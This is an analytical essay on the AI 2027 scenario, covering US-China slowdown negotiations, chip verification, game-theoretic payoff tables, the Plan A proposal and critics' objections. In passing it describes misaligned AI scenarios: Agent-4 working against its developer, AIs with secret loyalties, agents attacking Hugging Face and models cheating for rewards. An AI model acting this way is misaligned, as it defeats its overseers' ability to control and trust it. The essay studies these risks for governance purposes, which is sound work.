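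On 15 September, ETV Bharat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. This again shows that a company can hold back a model voluntarily. But relying on voluntary delays has limits, because each company decides for itself which concerns are serious enough to justify one, and a company that sees less danger can keep going while the others wait.

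Some employees went further than their companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. On 5 October, people who had recently left AI companies were among the witnesses at a New York City Council hearing on the risks. Like the whistleblower in *AI 2027*, they could make it politically harder to carry on, but they couldn't stop a training run. A company may also lose some of its most cautious people when they resign in protest, which makes it harder to win the next internal argument for a pause.

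President Trump showed no wish to make every American company stop at once. By 14 September he had rejected guardrails on AI, saying the only one it needed was a strong and smart president. On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The Associated Press reported that three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

The same day, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and not enforceable in court. It might make a company more likely to notice and report a warning sign, but it doesn't oblige the other companies to stop if one stops.

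Trump's position in September 2026 was close to that of the President in *AI 2027*, although some leaders of the real AI companies no longer sounded like OpenBrain's. If one of these companies found that its best model might be working against it, it could pause on its own, as OpenAI did. But its American rivals, which would be closer competitors than China, would be free to continue.

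## Whether the United States and China could agree to slow down in time

President Trump has refused to slow American AI, but that doesn't settle what he or a successor would do if China stopped as well. In *AI 2027*, a joint pause would give OpenBrain's researchers time to work without giving DeepCent the lead. Diplomats first consider a pause in August 2027 and return to the idea for almost a year, but people never reach an agreement on their own. The two-actor argument holds only if real governments would probably fail in the same way.

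### Why nobody signs

In the AI 2027 scenario, American diplomats ask in August 2027 whether the United States and China could halt research if someone found evidence of an AI going rogue, until they understood the threat. The question is still open two months later, when the committee hears such evidence about Agent-4.

In AI 2027, China wants a deal because it is behind, and the Americans see no need for one for the same reason. They still see no need when the race is level in the slowdown ending, because OpenBrain has more compute and expects to pull ahead again. The diplomats could pause development, merge the two research efforts into one international project, or set up an international regulator, but they do none of these.

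By then there is also little time to negotiate. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union lasted two and a half years, from November 1969 to May 1972. Takeoff in *AI 2027* lasts nine months, and by September 2027 the systems under discussion would be obsolete after two months of talks. Governments would probably need to agree on most of the terms and install most of the monitoring equipment before takeoff began.

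Engineers in both governments think monitoring could work, but neither government is convinced it would guarantee the other's honesty. AI Futures Project members think the fear of seeming to give in is the bigger problem, but reluctant politicians can use the technical doubts to justify not agreeing.

### Four ways to check an agreement

*AI 2027* lists four ways in which each country could check on the other.

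The cheapest way to verify an agreement to slow down is to rely on intelligence agencies, which could use spies, satellites and hacking to look for large training runs. This method is also the easiest to evade, because a country could train a model on a hidden server with very tight security.

The two countries could instead switch off their AI chips and let inspectors confirm that the chips stay off. This is simple and reliable, but both would have to give up a huge amount of valuable computing. Each would also assume that the other had kept a few secret clusters. The scenario treats such clusters as tolerable during a short pause, on the grounds that a cluster with 5% of the former compute could do research only about 5% as fast. A longer pause would favor whichever country was better at smuggling and spying.

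That 5% may understate how much research a hidden cluster could do. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect research to slow by much less than the cut in compute. If the relationship they guessed held for cuts this deep, a company with a twentieth of its compute would work at about 30% of its former speed, and a year of cheating would produce three and a half months of research instead of 18 days. The true figure is probably between the two, because a company whose researchers are AIs also needs chips to run them. Still, a hidden cluster could matter much sooner than the scenario suggests.

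A less costly option is to keep the chips running and attach devices that report what the chips are doing, but a country could tamper with the devices. The AIs in the story favour sealing each chip and its monitor inside a secure box that checks whether the chip is obeying the agreed rules. They are confident that this could work if each country helped to design the other's devices, supervised their installation and sent regular inspectors. The two countries would therefore need to cooperate a good deal before monitoring could start to replace trust.

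The last option is to question officials with an AI lie detector. Current lie detectors work badly. Advanced AI might improve them, but politicians have obvious reasons not to want a reliable one.

Better inspection can also make an agreement less attractive. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often exposes military secrets. Arms control is easiest when people can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when the technology is not already everywhere in the economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need enormous datacentres visible to satellites and because nobody would yet depend on its product. They suggest keeping the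 chips that run military AI away from the chips that train the largest models, so that inspecting one group would not expose the other.

A slowdown would be harder to verify once AI does the research. From outside, a datacentre running 300,000 copies of Agent-4 might look much like one answering customers' questions. Inspectors would have to know what the chips were computing, which companies and armies want to keep private. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) discusses two approaches to "verifiable confidential computing", which would let an inspector confirm that a computation follows the rules without seeing its contents.

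Supporters of a slowdown disagree about how much of the verification problem must be solved first. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* addresses the objection that countries would refuse any monitoring that might leak trade secrets, and argues that the technical obstacles are no reason to wait. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, accepts that verification might leak sensitive information and that the treaty would give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. It still favors signing, on the grounds that racing is more dangerous.

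The two AIs in the slowdown ending, Safer-4 and DeepCent-2, secure their bargain with a commitment device. Katzke and Futerman distinguish this from verification: verification shows each side what the other is doing, while a commitment device changes each side's incentives. They doubt that any realistic commitment between states could be strong enough when survival is at stake. Consensus-1 is strong enough because it puts the treaty above any later order, but people could not have built it in 2027. The two AIs also don't have to face voters or worry about looking weak.

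### A payoff table for two governments

Whether verification would be enough depends on what each government wants. This example gives both governments the earlier values of 100 for winning with a safe system, 80 for a joint pause and 0 for losing control, and adds a value of 20 for coming second to a safe rival. It assumes that each has an even chance of being first if both race, that a loss of control is equally bad for both countries whoever built the system, and that pausing carries no risk of losing control. The table gives the average result, with the American value first.

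| Chance that racing ends in loss of control | American choice | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Pause | 80, 80 | 18, 90 |
| 10% | Race | 90, 18 | 54, 54 |
| 40% | Pause | 80, 80 | 12, 60 |
| 40% | Race | 60, 12 | 36, 36 |

At a 10% chance of losing control, the United States does better by racing, whether China races or pauses. If China pauses, racing is worth 90 and pausing 80. If China races, racing is worth 54 and pausing 18. China has the same payoffs, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 54, though each would get 80 if both paused.

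If both governments put the danger at 40%, racing is still the better reply to a rival that races (a payoff of 36 against 12), but pausing is now the better reply to a rival that pauses (80 against 60). This is a trust dilemma, in which each government will pause if it is confident enough that the other will. The game becomes a trust dilemma once the estimate rises above 20%, the same threshold as before. A change in the governments' estimate is enough to cause this shift, even if the chips, companies and inspectors stay the same.

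Besides misalignment, Katzke and Futerman count towards that estimate the risk of war and the risk that whoever controls a superintelligence takes over the country that built it. A government that saw a 10% chance of losing control and a separate 15% chance of a war just as bad would face a combined risk of about 24%. It would be in a trust dilemma even if it didn't think misalignment especially likely.

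In a trust dilemma, a government can have good reason to pause without being certain that its rival will too. If the chance of losing control is 40%, the United States should pause if it is at least 55% confident that China will do the same. If the chance is 70%, about 19% confidence is enough, because winning the race is worth so little. Katzke and Futerman's own table gives 10 to each country if both hold back, 1 to each if both race, and 2 to a country that races alone while the other gets 0. With those payoffs, 11% confidence is enough. They conclude that verification "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation".

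A government might race to build superintelligence even if it recognizes the danger. For example, it might think that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of a disastrous loss of control, but that holding back leaves a 20% chance that China will build it. If the government considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will choose to build. If an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to 5%, the same government would do better to hold back.

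Inspections can help in a prisoner's dilemma too, if they detect cheating quickly. A government that cheats gets 90 only if the other keeps pausing. If the other notices in time and starts racing again, the cheater gets 54 instead of the 80 it would have got if both had kept pausing. A fast takeoff makes it much harder to notice in time, since a delay of a few weeks might let the cheater get decisively ahead.

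### When a moratorium is in both countries' interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out more generally when two self-interested states would stop. In their model a state can race, which brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its system as safe as possible. Racing improves its chance of winning. Besides the gap in capability between the two states, the result depends on three quantities:

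- *W*, the winner's advantage, runs from 0, where coming second costs nothing, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- *C* is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, compared with a benefit of 1 from winning safely.
- *σ* (sigma) measures technological uncertainty. When it is small, the state with the advantage almost always wins.

A joint pause is stable, meaning that neither state would gain by breaking it alone, when

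C > (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15 ÷ σ)) × P − 1.

*P* is the leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. The formula describes the state that is behind, which has more reason to break a pause. For the leader, *P* is replaced by the other state's chance of winning, which is smaller, so the leader needs less persuading to keep a pause.

For two equally capable states, the formulas give these thresholds:

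| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | A joint pause is stable if C is above | Pausing is best even against a racing rival if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if they think catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. The thresholds fall when winning matters less or when nobody is sure who would win. A government that thought human extinction was ten times as bad as victory is good would pause even if its rival kept racing, because racing would raise the risk of extinction.

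When one state is well ahead, the model produces a fourth situation, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". If *W* is 1, *σ* is 0.1, *C* is 2 and the leader has an 88% chance of winning, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the follower asks for a pause and the leader refuses.

Two assumptions explain most of the difference. In the model, a leader that pauses while its rival races is still likely to win, though its chance falls from 88% to about 62%. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's leaders think pausing alone could lose them the race. The model also assumes that someone always wins. Even after a joint pause, one state gets superintelligence first, so a follower that expects to lose gains little from waiting. In AI 2027, China's General Secretary wants a pause because it would keep the Americans from getting the power to overthrow him. A follower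 like him would care a great deal about what happens when the pause ends.

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising, which would bring a stable moratorium closer. They cite polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, as well as open letters from researchers and the AI safety institutes that governments set up from 2023. This is better evidence of public opinion than of the views of the people who would sign a treaty. They also cite President Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

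### Disagreement, hidden projects and a leader who expects to win

Both papers mostly assume that the two governments see the same danger. In *AI 2027* the governments don't, and Roussel and colleagues list differing beliefs among their model's omissions.

If the United States puts the chance of losing control at 10% and China puts it at 40%, the payoff table shows that the United States does better by racing, whatever China does. China would join a pause, but it races because it expects the United States to race. An informal agreement to pause therefore fails, but a treaty that both sides can enforce could still work, because even on the American estimate a joint pause is worth 80 and an open race only 54.

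Hidden projects are less damaging than they first appear, for a similar reason. An agreement only has to be better than the race that would happen without it, not as good as a perfect pause. On the American figures, a pause in which China secretly raced and won would be worth 18. The United States should still prefer the agreement to an open race as long as it thinks the chance of this is below about 42%. A secret project with few chips might also lose or get caught, which would make the agreement safer. But officials will be blamed for signing a treaty if they later discover cheating, and not for failing to sign a better one.

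A country that expects to win the race is a more serious problem for negotiators. The table assumes an even race. If the United States is instead 90% sure of finishing first and still sees a 10% chance of losing control, an open race is worth about 83 to it, slightly more than the joint pause. The American government would then not want the treaty even if perfect inspections let it trust China completely. At 90% confidence of finishing first, it would prefer the race whenever it put the chance of losing control below 13%.

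China could then make the pause more attractive, for instance by offering concessions on trade or Taiwan. In this example, concessions worth four points would be enough. In the race ending, the President turns down unprecedented concessions, so he must think either that the danger is very small or that victory is worth far more than anything China could offer. Evidence of misalignment could change his mind about the danger, and the alignment team is the most likely source of that evidence. OpenBrain's failure to investigate Agent-4 properly therefore also makes a treaty less likely.

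The best time to negotiate would be while the lead is still small and neither country knows who will win. But the danger also seems most remote then, and politicians have the least reason to put much effort into negotiating.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Even a leader that doesn't fear its own AI might fear its rival. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for sole dominance in AI would sabotage the project. It might begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb datacentres. Since every major power could do this to the others, none could expect its own bid to succeed. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already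 roughly in this position.

In the payoff table, the threat of sabotage lowers the value of racing alone. At a 10% chance of losing control, racing while China pauses is worth 90 to the United States. If successful sabotage would reduce that to 50, pausing is better when the chance of successful sabotage is above 25%. Deterrence could therefore restrain a government that safety arguments cannot persuade because it thinks misalignment is nonsense.

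The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after a visible attack, whereas a saboteur has to act beforehand, on suspicion, against research that mostly happens inside a rival's computers. Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A state that can't tell how close its rival is to superintelligence might strike too late or start a war over a false alarm.

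Sabotage may also fail, as the first American cyberattacks on DeepCent mostly do in *AI 2027*. Bombing would be more reliable, but the other side might retaliate. Katzke and Futerman fear that a government could convince itself to launch a limited strike, believing that the war would stay limited. They cite a study of war games about AI races in which the runners-up regularly entered direct military conflict. That finding makes the threat of attack more believable, but it also gives reason to doubt that the threat would prevent war.

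The slowdown ending contains a rough test of the idea. By February 2028 China is making vague threats, some of them nuclear, but the President races anyway and hopes that China won't follow through. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make clearer threats, which might have worked better. But a President who wrongly assumed China was bluffing would learn of the mistake only when China attacked.

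### AI 2040: Plan A

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project recommends a slowdown called Plan A. The commentary *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as essentially an arms control deal. The United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI, so that each could take time over safety without worrying that the other was cutting corners.

Under the deal, neither country would have to stop developing AI. National regulators would check one another, and runaway self-improvement like OpenBrain's would be forbidden. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Axios that the aim was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The world would spend the extra years solving alignment and keeping the process reversible. Even with the slowdown, economic growth would roughly double every year.

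Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the deal is meant to work without trust. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, track existing ones and audit each other's datacentres. Few factories can make advanced chips, so counting the chips is more feasible than it sounds. Each country would install devices in the other's facilities that could enforce a pause in training. Companies would have to publish their research, which would make it harder to hide a dangerous breakthrough or to train an AI with secret loyalties.

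To help enforce the deal, each country would put its newest computers where the other could reach them. A government that broke the deal would then risk losing the chips that made breaking it worthwhile. This uses the threat of sabotage, but ties it to agreed rules and to inspections that show when somebody has broken them. It therefore deals with the main weakness of Hendrycks's proposal, which is that nobody can be sure when to strike.

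The plan also addresses the leading country's usual objection to pausing, because the United States would not have to stop while China caught up. But it would have to give up hope of a decisive victory. The AI Futures Project's games suggest that much depends on its willingness to do so, since in the version where a pause succeeded, the American government was already worried about AI and unusually competent.

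In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox introduced, Kokotajlo gave the plan a 5–20% chance of happening and put the risk of catastrophe at about 15% even if it did. Together, these estimates imply a 4–17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the deal would still require a lot of trust. Each government would have to trust the other's first declaration of how much compute it had, the inspectors, the monitoring devices and the bodies that settle disputes, and believe that the inspectors weren't spies. Friedman points out that the plan covers about 99% of the world's AI compute, although many of the essential systems don't exist yet by the AI Futures Project's own assessment. Core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule.

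Even the missing 1% of the world's compute could matter, because it is a twentieth of what OpenBrain, the leading company, has in August 2027. If Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess about research with fewer chips holds at that scale, a secret project with all of the missing 1% could work at nearly a third of the leader's unrestricted speed. Over ten years it would do about three years' worth of the research that the deal was supposed to prevent. But the undeclared chips would probably be old, scattered and held in several countries, and a project that size would be hard to keep secret for so long. A new kind of AI that needed far fewer chips would be harder to deal with, since the plan depends on counting them.

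*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the plan's openness about research but calls it only half a deal. The plan describes in detail how to make the use of compute visible to both governments, but it has no procedure for deciding what to allow. If American regulators thought a Chinese model was misaligned and Chinese regulators disagreed, someone would have to settle the dispute. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the two countries have almost the same argument about DeepCent-2 and fail to resolve it. A rule agreed in advance, such as requiring both regulators to approve each increase in capability, would at least prevent either country from going ahead during a dispute, but it would also let either country hold up the other for reasons unrelated to safety.

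The deal may not last, either. Friedman doubts that good monitoring can give the two states a reason to stay in it as their leaders and relative power change. The plan's supporters partly accept this, because they expect that the treaty could eventually break down and the race resume. They therefore want alignment research to advance faster than AI capabilities while the treaty lasts. A treaty that collapsed after four years would still provide many times the three months OpenBrain needs in the slowdown ending. Whether that would be enough depends on how hard alignment is.

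### The dialogue announced in September 2026

The real governments have begun to talk about AI. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The United States said both sides had agreed on that name. According to Reuters, Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term. China's statement, which The Express Tribune reported, called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

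The difference in names may only be diplomatic habit. It could also mean that the Americans want to discuss superintelligence while the Chinese want to discuss AI more generally, which would fit the evidence that China's government cares more about using AI throughout its economy. If China isn't racing, it would give up little by agreeing not to race, though it might still object to foreign inspectors in its datacentres.

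The incident channel could be the more useful of the two. In *AI 2027*, the Americans warn China about DeepCent-2 only in June 2028, when the Chinese have good reason to suspect a trick. Two governments that had spent a year exchanging reports on smaller incidents, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, might find such a warning easier to believe. They might also come closer to agreeing on how great the danger is, which matters a great deal, judging by the payoff table.

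A channel and a dialogue don't limit either country's research, so in early October 2026 the United States and China were at about the stage that the diplomats in *AI 2027* reach in August 2027. Those diplomats ask whether the two sides could halt research together and how anyone would verify it. The real diplomats had the advantage of starting before AI was doing most of the research. The next exchange was due by November.

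## What one detailed scenario can and cannot show

Real talks between the United States and China could go quite differently from those in *AI 2027*. How much the scenario should change readers' expectations depends on what they use it for. A scenario can show that an outcome is possible, help people estimate how likely it is, or help them find the decisions that matter most. *AI 2027* is fairly good evidence that a two-actor catastrophe is possible but poor evidence of how likely one is. It can also help readers identify important decisions, although its two endings probably make one vote look more decisive than its authors think it is.

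### Whether every step could happen

A scenario can show that an outcome is possible, but only if each step could follow from the one before. Detail helps readers check each step. For example, a reader, Wei Dai, asked why Agent-4, which runs OpenBrain's network security, lets the company lock its copies' shared memory without resisting. In the AI Futures Project's roundup of early reactions, Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He had already considered it but kept the scene because Agent-4 might be much worse at office politics than at AI research, or the committee might act before Agent-4 heard of the decision. He also suggested that readers could treat the objection as a reason to doubt the slowdown ending.

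In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that each new Agent is far more impressive than the last, with no real explanation of how anyone could build it. He calls AI 2027 "a work of fiction, not a work of science". AI 2027 does name some methods, such as Agent-3's unreadable form of reasoning, but naming them doesn't show that they would work well enough. The scenario is more convincing about people, because if a company could build something like Agent-4, executives and officials wouldn't have to do anything very strange for the race ending to happen.

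### Multiplying the premises

The two-actor argument's five premises could each be likely and still be unlikely to all hold. If each has a 70% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

People reading a story easily miss that each added detail makes it less likely to be true. Marcus compares AI 2027 to the "Linda" problem, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a woman with strong political convictions. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Adding "feminist" made the answer fit Linda's description better, even though it also made the answer less likely to be true.

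Marcus also multiplies probabilities, but he starts with much lower ones. He supposes that the scenario's race ending requires eight independent steps, gives each a 5% chance, and gets about one in 26 billion. He concludes that an asteroid is vastly more likely to hit him. His answer depends almost entirely on the 5%, which he calls generous but doesn't defend for each step. At 50% per step, the result would be 0.4%, and at 90% it would be 43%. Some of his steps are also predictions about dates, and he acknowledges that a delay in one step would push back the later ones.

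Even if 17% is right, it covers only one route to catastrophe. If people lost control of AI in some other way in a tenth of the remaining cases, the total risk would be about 25%.

The premises probably aren't independent. Hostility between the United States and China would make a determined Chinese pursuit, a refusal to pause and a failure to reach an agreement all more likely. Suppose relations are equally likely to be hostile or calm, and that each premise has a 90% chance of holding under hostile relations and a 50% chance under calm ones. Each premise still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is 31%, compared with 17% if they were independent.

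Dependence between the premises can also lower the figure, because stronger warning signs make leaders less likely to refuse a pause. If we know only that each of the five premises has a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true could be anywhere from 0 to 70%. Estimating the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true avoids this problem.

Even a writer who picks the most likely course of events will usually be wrong. A writer named Yitzi responded to *AI 2027* with a scenario in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest all delay AI. The AI Futures Project replied that each shock might have a 30% chance, too low to include in a best guess, although at least one would probably happen. If the three are independent, a scenario with no shocks is more likely than any other combination, but it has only a 34% chance of being right.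 The group says this is partly why its median date for AGI was later than its most likely year.

### What the two endings can show

In an experiment, researchers change one condition and observe what follows. AI 2027 also changes one condition, the committee's vote, but its two endings are imagined, not observed. They therefore reflect beliefs about what depends on the vote and are not evidence that those beliefs are correct.

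The two endings of AI 2027 aren't a very clear record of what its authors believed, because they were aiming for a good outcome when they wrote the slowdown ending. Suppose they thought people would lose control 80% of the time after a vote to continue and 60% after a vote to slow down. With only one story for each vote, one ending in extinction and the other in survival, that difference of 20 percentage points looks like 100.

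Kokotajlo seems to think that three months of alignment work like OpenBrain's would usually be too little. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) introduced, he found solving alignment in three months absurd and said it would probably take more than a year.

The endings also don't vary the condition that matters most to the two-actor argument, since neither includes an agreement on a joint pause before superintelligence. Testing whether a lack of coordination caused the catastrophe would take a third ending, in which the President accepts China's offer in November 2027. *AI 2040* comes closest, but as Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A*, its America has extra foresight and makes only good choices. Comparing it with *AI 2027* therefore mixes the effect of a treaty with the effect of wiser leaders.

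Saffron Huang, who studies AI's effects on society at Anthropic, finds it odd and rather bleak that two committee members decide between extinction and a flourishing future. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she and her interviewer, Jessica, say they would have preferred many branches, so that readers could see which choices lead where. Two branches are too few to show whether the outcome depends heavily on the committee's vote or whether, say, nearly all of 10,000 branches would end badly however the committee voted.

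Scenarios by other people would help. The AI Futures Project offered prizes for them, and Alexander hoped that readers who disagreed would "write their own thing". Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027* quotes that remark, responds with its own predictions, and calls the original ones "way off". But people who write in reply to *AI 2027* tend to start from its questions, so ten replies are less informative than ten independent forecasts. It would be better to give several teams the same facts and have them work separately until they finish.

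Repeated games could test the human decisions more directly, but many would be needed. If players stopped the leading project in 60% of games without a close rival and 40% of games with one, organisers would need about 95 games of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The AI 2027 team drew on about 25 exercises, and the facilitators of Intelligence Rising took four years to run 43. The organisers would also have to vary the warning signs and the players. Even then, the games would not show how a misaligned AI would behave.

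Bets are another possible test. Jan Kulveit, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, risked $800 to win $100 on *AI 2027* turning out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast. Those odds make sense only if he was at least 89% confident of winning. The AI Futures Project found that most of the bets people offered depended on whether AI would take off in 2027 or 2028, and it wanted more bets on what would happen if takeoff began. Those would be more relevant to the two-actor argument, which depends much more on how governments and companies behave during a takeoff than on the year it happens.

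### Finding decisions that matter

Because the five probabilities multiply, halving any one of them halves the chance of the whole sequence, so it makes sense to look for the premise that is easiest to change. However, making this particular catastrophe less likely doesn't always make people safer. If OpenBrain stopped looking for warning signs, its leaders could no longer ignore them as they do in the scenario, but they would be more likely to miss a misaligned system.

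It is safer to look for decisions that help in many scenarios. Keeping a model's reasoning readable and protecting whistleblowers would be useful whether there is one rival or five, and whether takeoff lasts nine months or three years. But merging the American companies helps only if China is close behind and the people running the merged project are trustworthy.

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, DeepCent catches up when OpenBrain slows down. Kokotajlo has since changed his own view of slowing down alone. According to the summary of his 2026 interview, he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects an American slowdown to slow China as well, because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. Readers who concluded from the scenario that a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead may want to reconsider.

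### Whether vivid detail makes people believe too much

Marcus thinks *AI 2027* persuades readers mostly through narrative technique. With help from the novelist Ewan Morrison, he identified several devices, such as moving from how a system works to what the President hears about it. His view is plausible, but he doesn't measure what readers came to believe. Someone could test it by giving one group the story and another only the supporting forecasts, then comparing their estimates.

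*The practical value of flawed models* replies that most people are underreacting to AI, so those who change their plans after reading *AI 2027* are acting more sensibly than most. If that is true, it defends the story's effect on readers but not its method. Suppose a reader raises her estimate of the danger from 1% to 10% when the right figure is 20%. The story has made her more accurate, but it might have raised her estimate just as much if the right figure were 0.1%.

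The authors mainly argue that a concrete forecast is easier to check than a vague one. Huang found this one harder to check, because she couldn't easily tell which details the authors stood behind or which research supported those details. She also disliked what she saw as a mixed message, in which the authors emphasise their forecasting credentials and present one precise timeline, then say that the uncertainty around it is very wide. Jessica expected them to explain away any missed date as consistent with the general trend. They have since graded their 2025 predictions and reported that progress was slower than they forecast, which partly answers her concern.

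### Whether forecasting a race helps to cause one

Huang's broader objection is that prominent forecasters help shape the future they predict. If a forecast makes an outcome look inevitable, people may stop trying to prevent it. One of Huang's friends, who works in AI safety, found *AI 2027* depressing and discouraging.

Marcus applies the objection to the race. He thinks stories about conflict between the United States and China feed the worst fears of hawks in both countries, who then give more money and power to the companies in the race. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, similarly warns that the Manhattan Project for AGI proposed by a congressional commission might prompt China to start its own.

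Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors emphatically deny wanting a self-fulfilling prophecy, but a forecast can have effects that its authors don't want.

By Huang's account, Kokotajlo replied that he didn't expect to influence events very much. He said that policy recommendations would come later and make more sense once people understood where the world was heading by default. He also preferred a broad public conversation to having a few powerful people use their influence privately. Huang thought he underrated his influence and should have published the recommendations with the scenario. She was probably right about his influence, since almost a million people visited the website within weeks. The recommendations, *AI 2040*, came out 15 months after the scenario.

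*AI 2027* can't have started the American talk of a race. Mateusz thinks the argument for racing became prominent in 2024, mainly through Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. The congressional commission also made its recommendation before *AI 2027* came out. At most, the scenario strengthened a belief that many officials already held.

Some readers fear a different kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, in which AI systems learn to misbehave from stories about evil AI in their training data. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* accepts that this can happen, but usually only when the stories are extremely prominent in the training data and there is little later training to correct the behaviour. In the experiment it describes, every kind of later training that addressed the model's behaviour greatly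 reduced its tendency to cheat for rewards.

### Who wins in the story and who profits from it

In the only ending where people survive, the United States effectively controls the world. Vitalik Buterin describes that outcome as utopia "from the US perspective". The blogger SE Gyges, in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, objects that the Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings and only an American one is ever aligned. A reader could easily conclude from this that the safest policy is to beat China.

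The race ending is probably the best reply, because the United States keeps its lead and everyone dies anyway. A commenter, S.K., pointed out that DeepCent would probably build a misaligned AI even if it had no American rivals. Gyges answered that the authors shouldn't have made the race the main plot if they didn't want readers to think it mattered who won.

Many early readers thought AI 2027 underestimated China. The AI Futures Project stood by its forecast and replied that even a small lead is enough in a very fast takeoff. This explains why the leader would stay ahead, but the forecast that the leader would be American relies largely on China's shortage of chips.

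Critics also say the story flatters AI companies. Marcus calls such work "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, which need investors to believe AGI is near. Gyges reads the scenario as a variation on OpenAI's business plan, since the government closes its competitors' projects and sells it their computing power. The authors say they do not want to hype AI but find it strikingly plausible that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. S.K. adds that Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety concerns. Gyges replies that someone can leave a company over one disagreement and still share most of its assumptions.

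AI 2027 portrays its executives as ignoring warnings and fooling themselves. But investors may care more about a product's power than its managers' conduct, so the story could help the companies even while criticising them. Marcus doesn't identify any investment that the story caused, though, and investors already seemed eager. The AI Futures Project notes that the start-up Safe Superintelligence was worth $30 billion before it had made a product.

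### What officials did after reading it

*AI 2027* quickly reached readers well outside AI research. Within weeks, its authors had given talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists. By July 2026, Rodriguez and Cox estimated that it had millions of readers.

The best-documented reader of *AI 2027* in government is the American Vice President, JD Vance. On 15 May 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, in which he interviewed Kokotajlo. Six days later he released *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, in which Vance mentioned that he had read the paper by Douthat's earlier guest.

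*SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes an exchange in which Douthat asked Vance whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well, and Americans might then be "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

Gyges thinks this shows that *AI 2027* completely failed to make officials take a pause seriously. Another commenter called that uncharitable, because American officials had been thinking about competition with China for over a decade and Vice President Vance had not dismissed a pause outright. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #117*, also thought Vance was seriously considering the problem. Both readings fit what Vance said. To tell whether *AI 2027* moved him towards racing or restraint, we would need to know how he would have answered the same question before he read it.

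Vance's later remarks don't settle whether he would support a pause. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reported his unease about people treating AI as a person and about some of its uses, which set him apart from the rest of the administration. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, calls his position a "half-skeptical act" and a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism.

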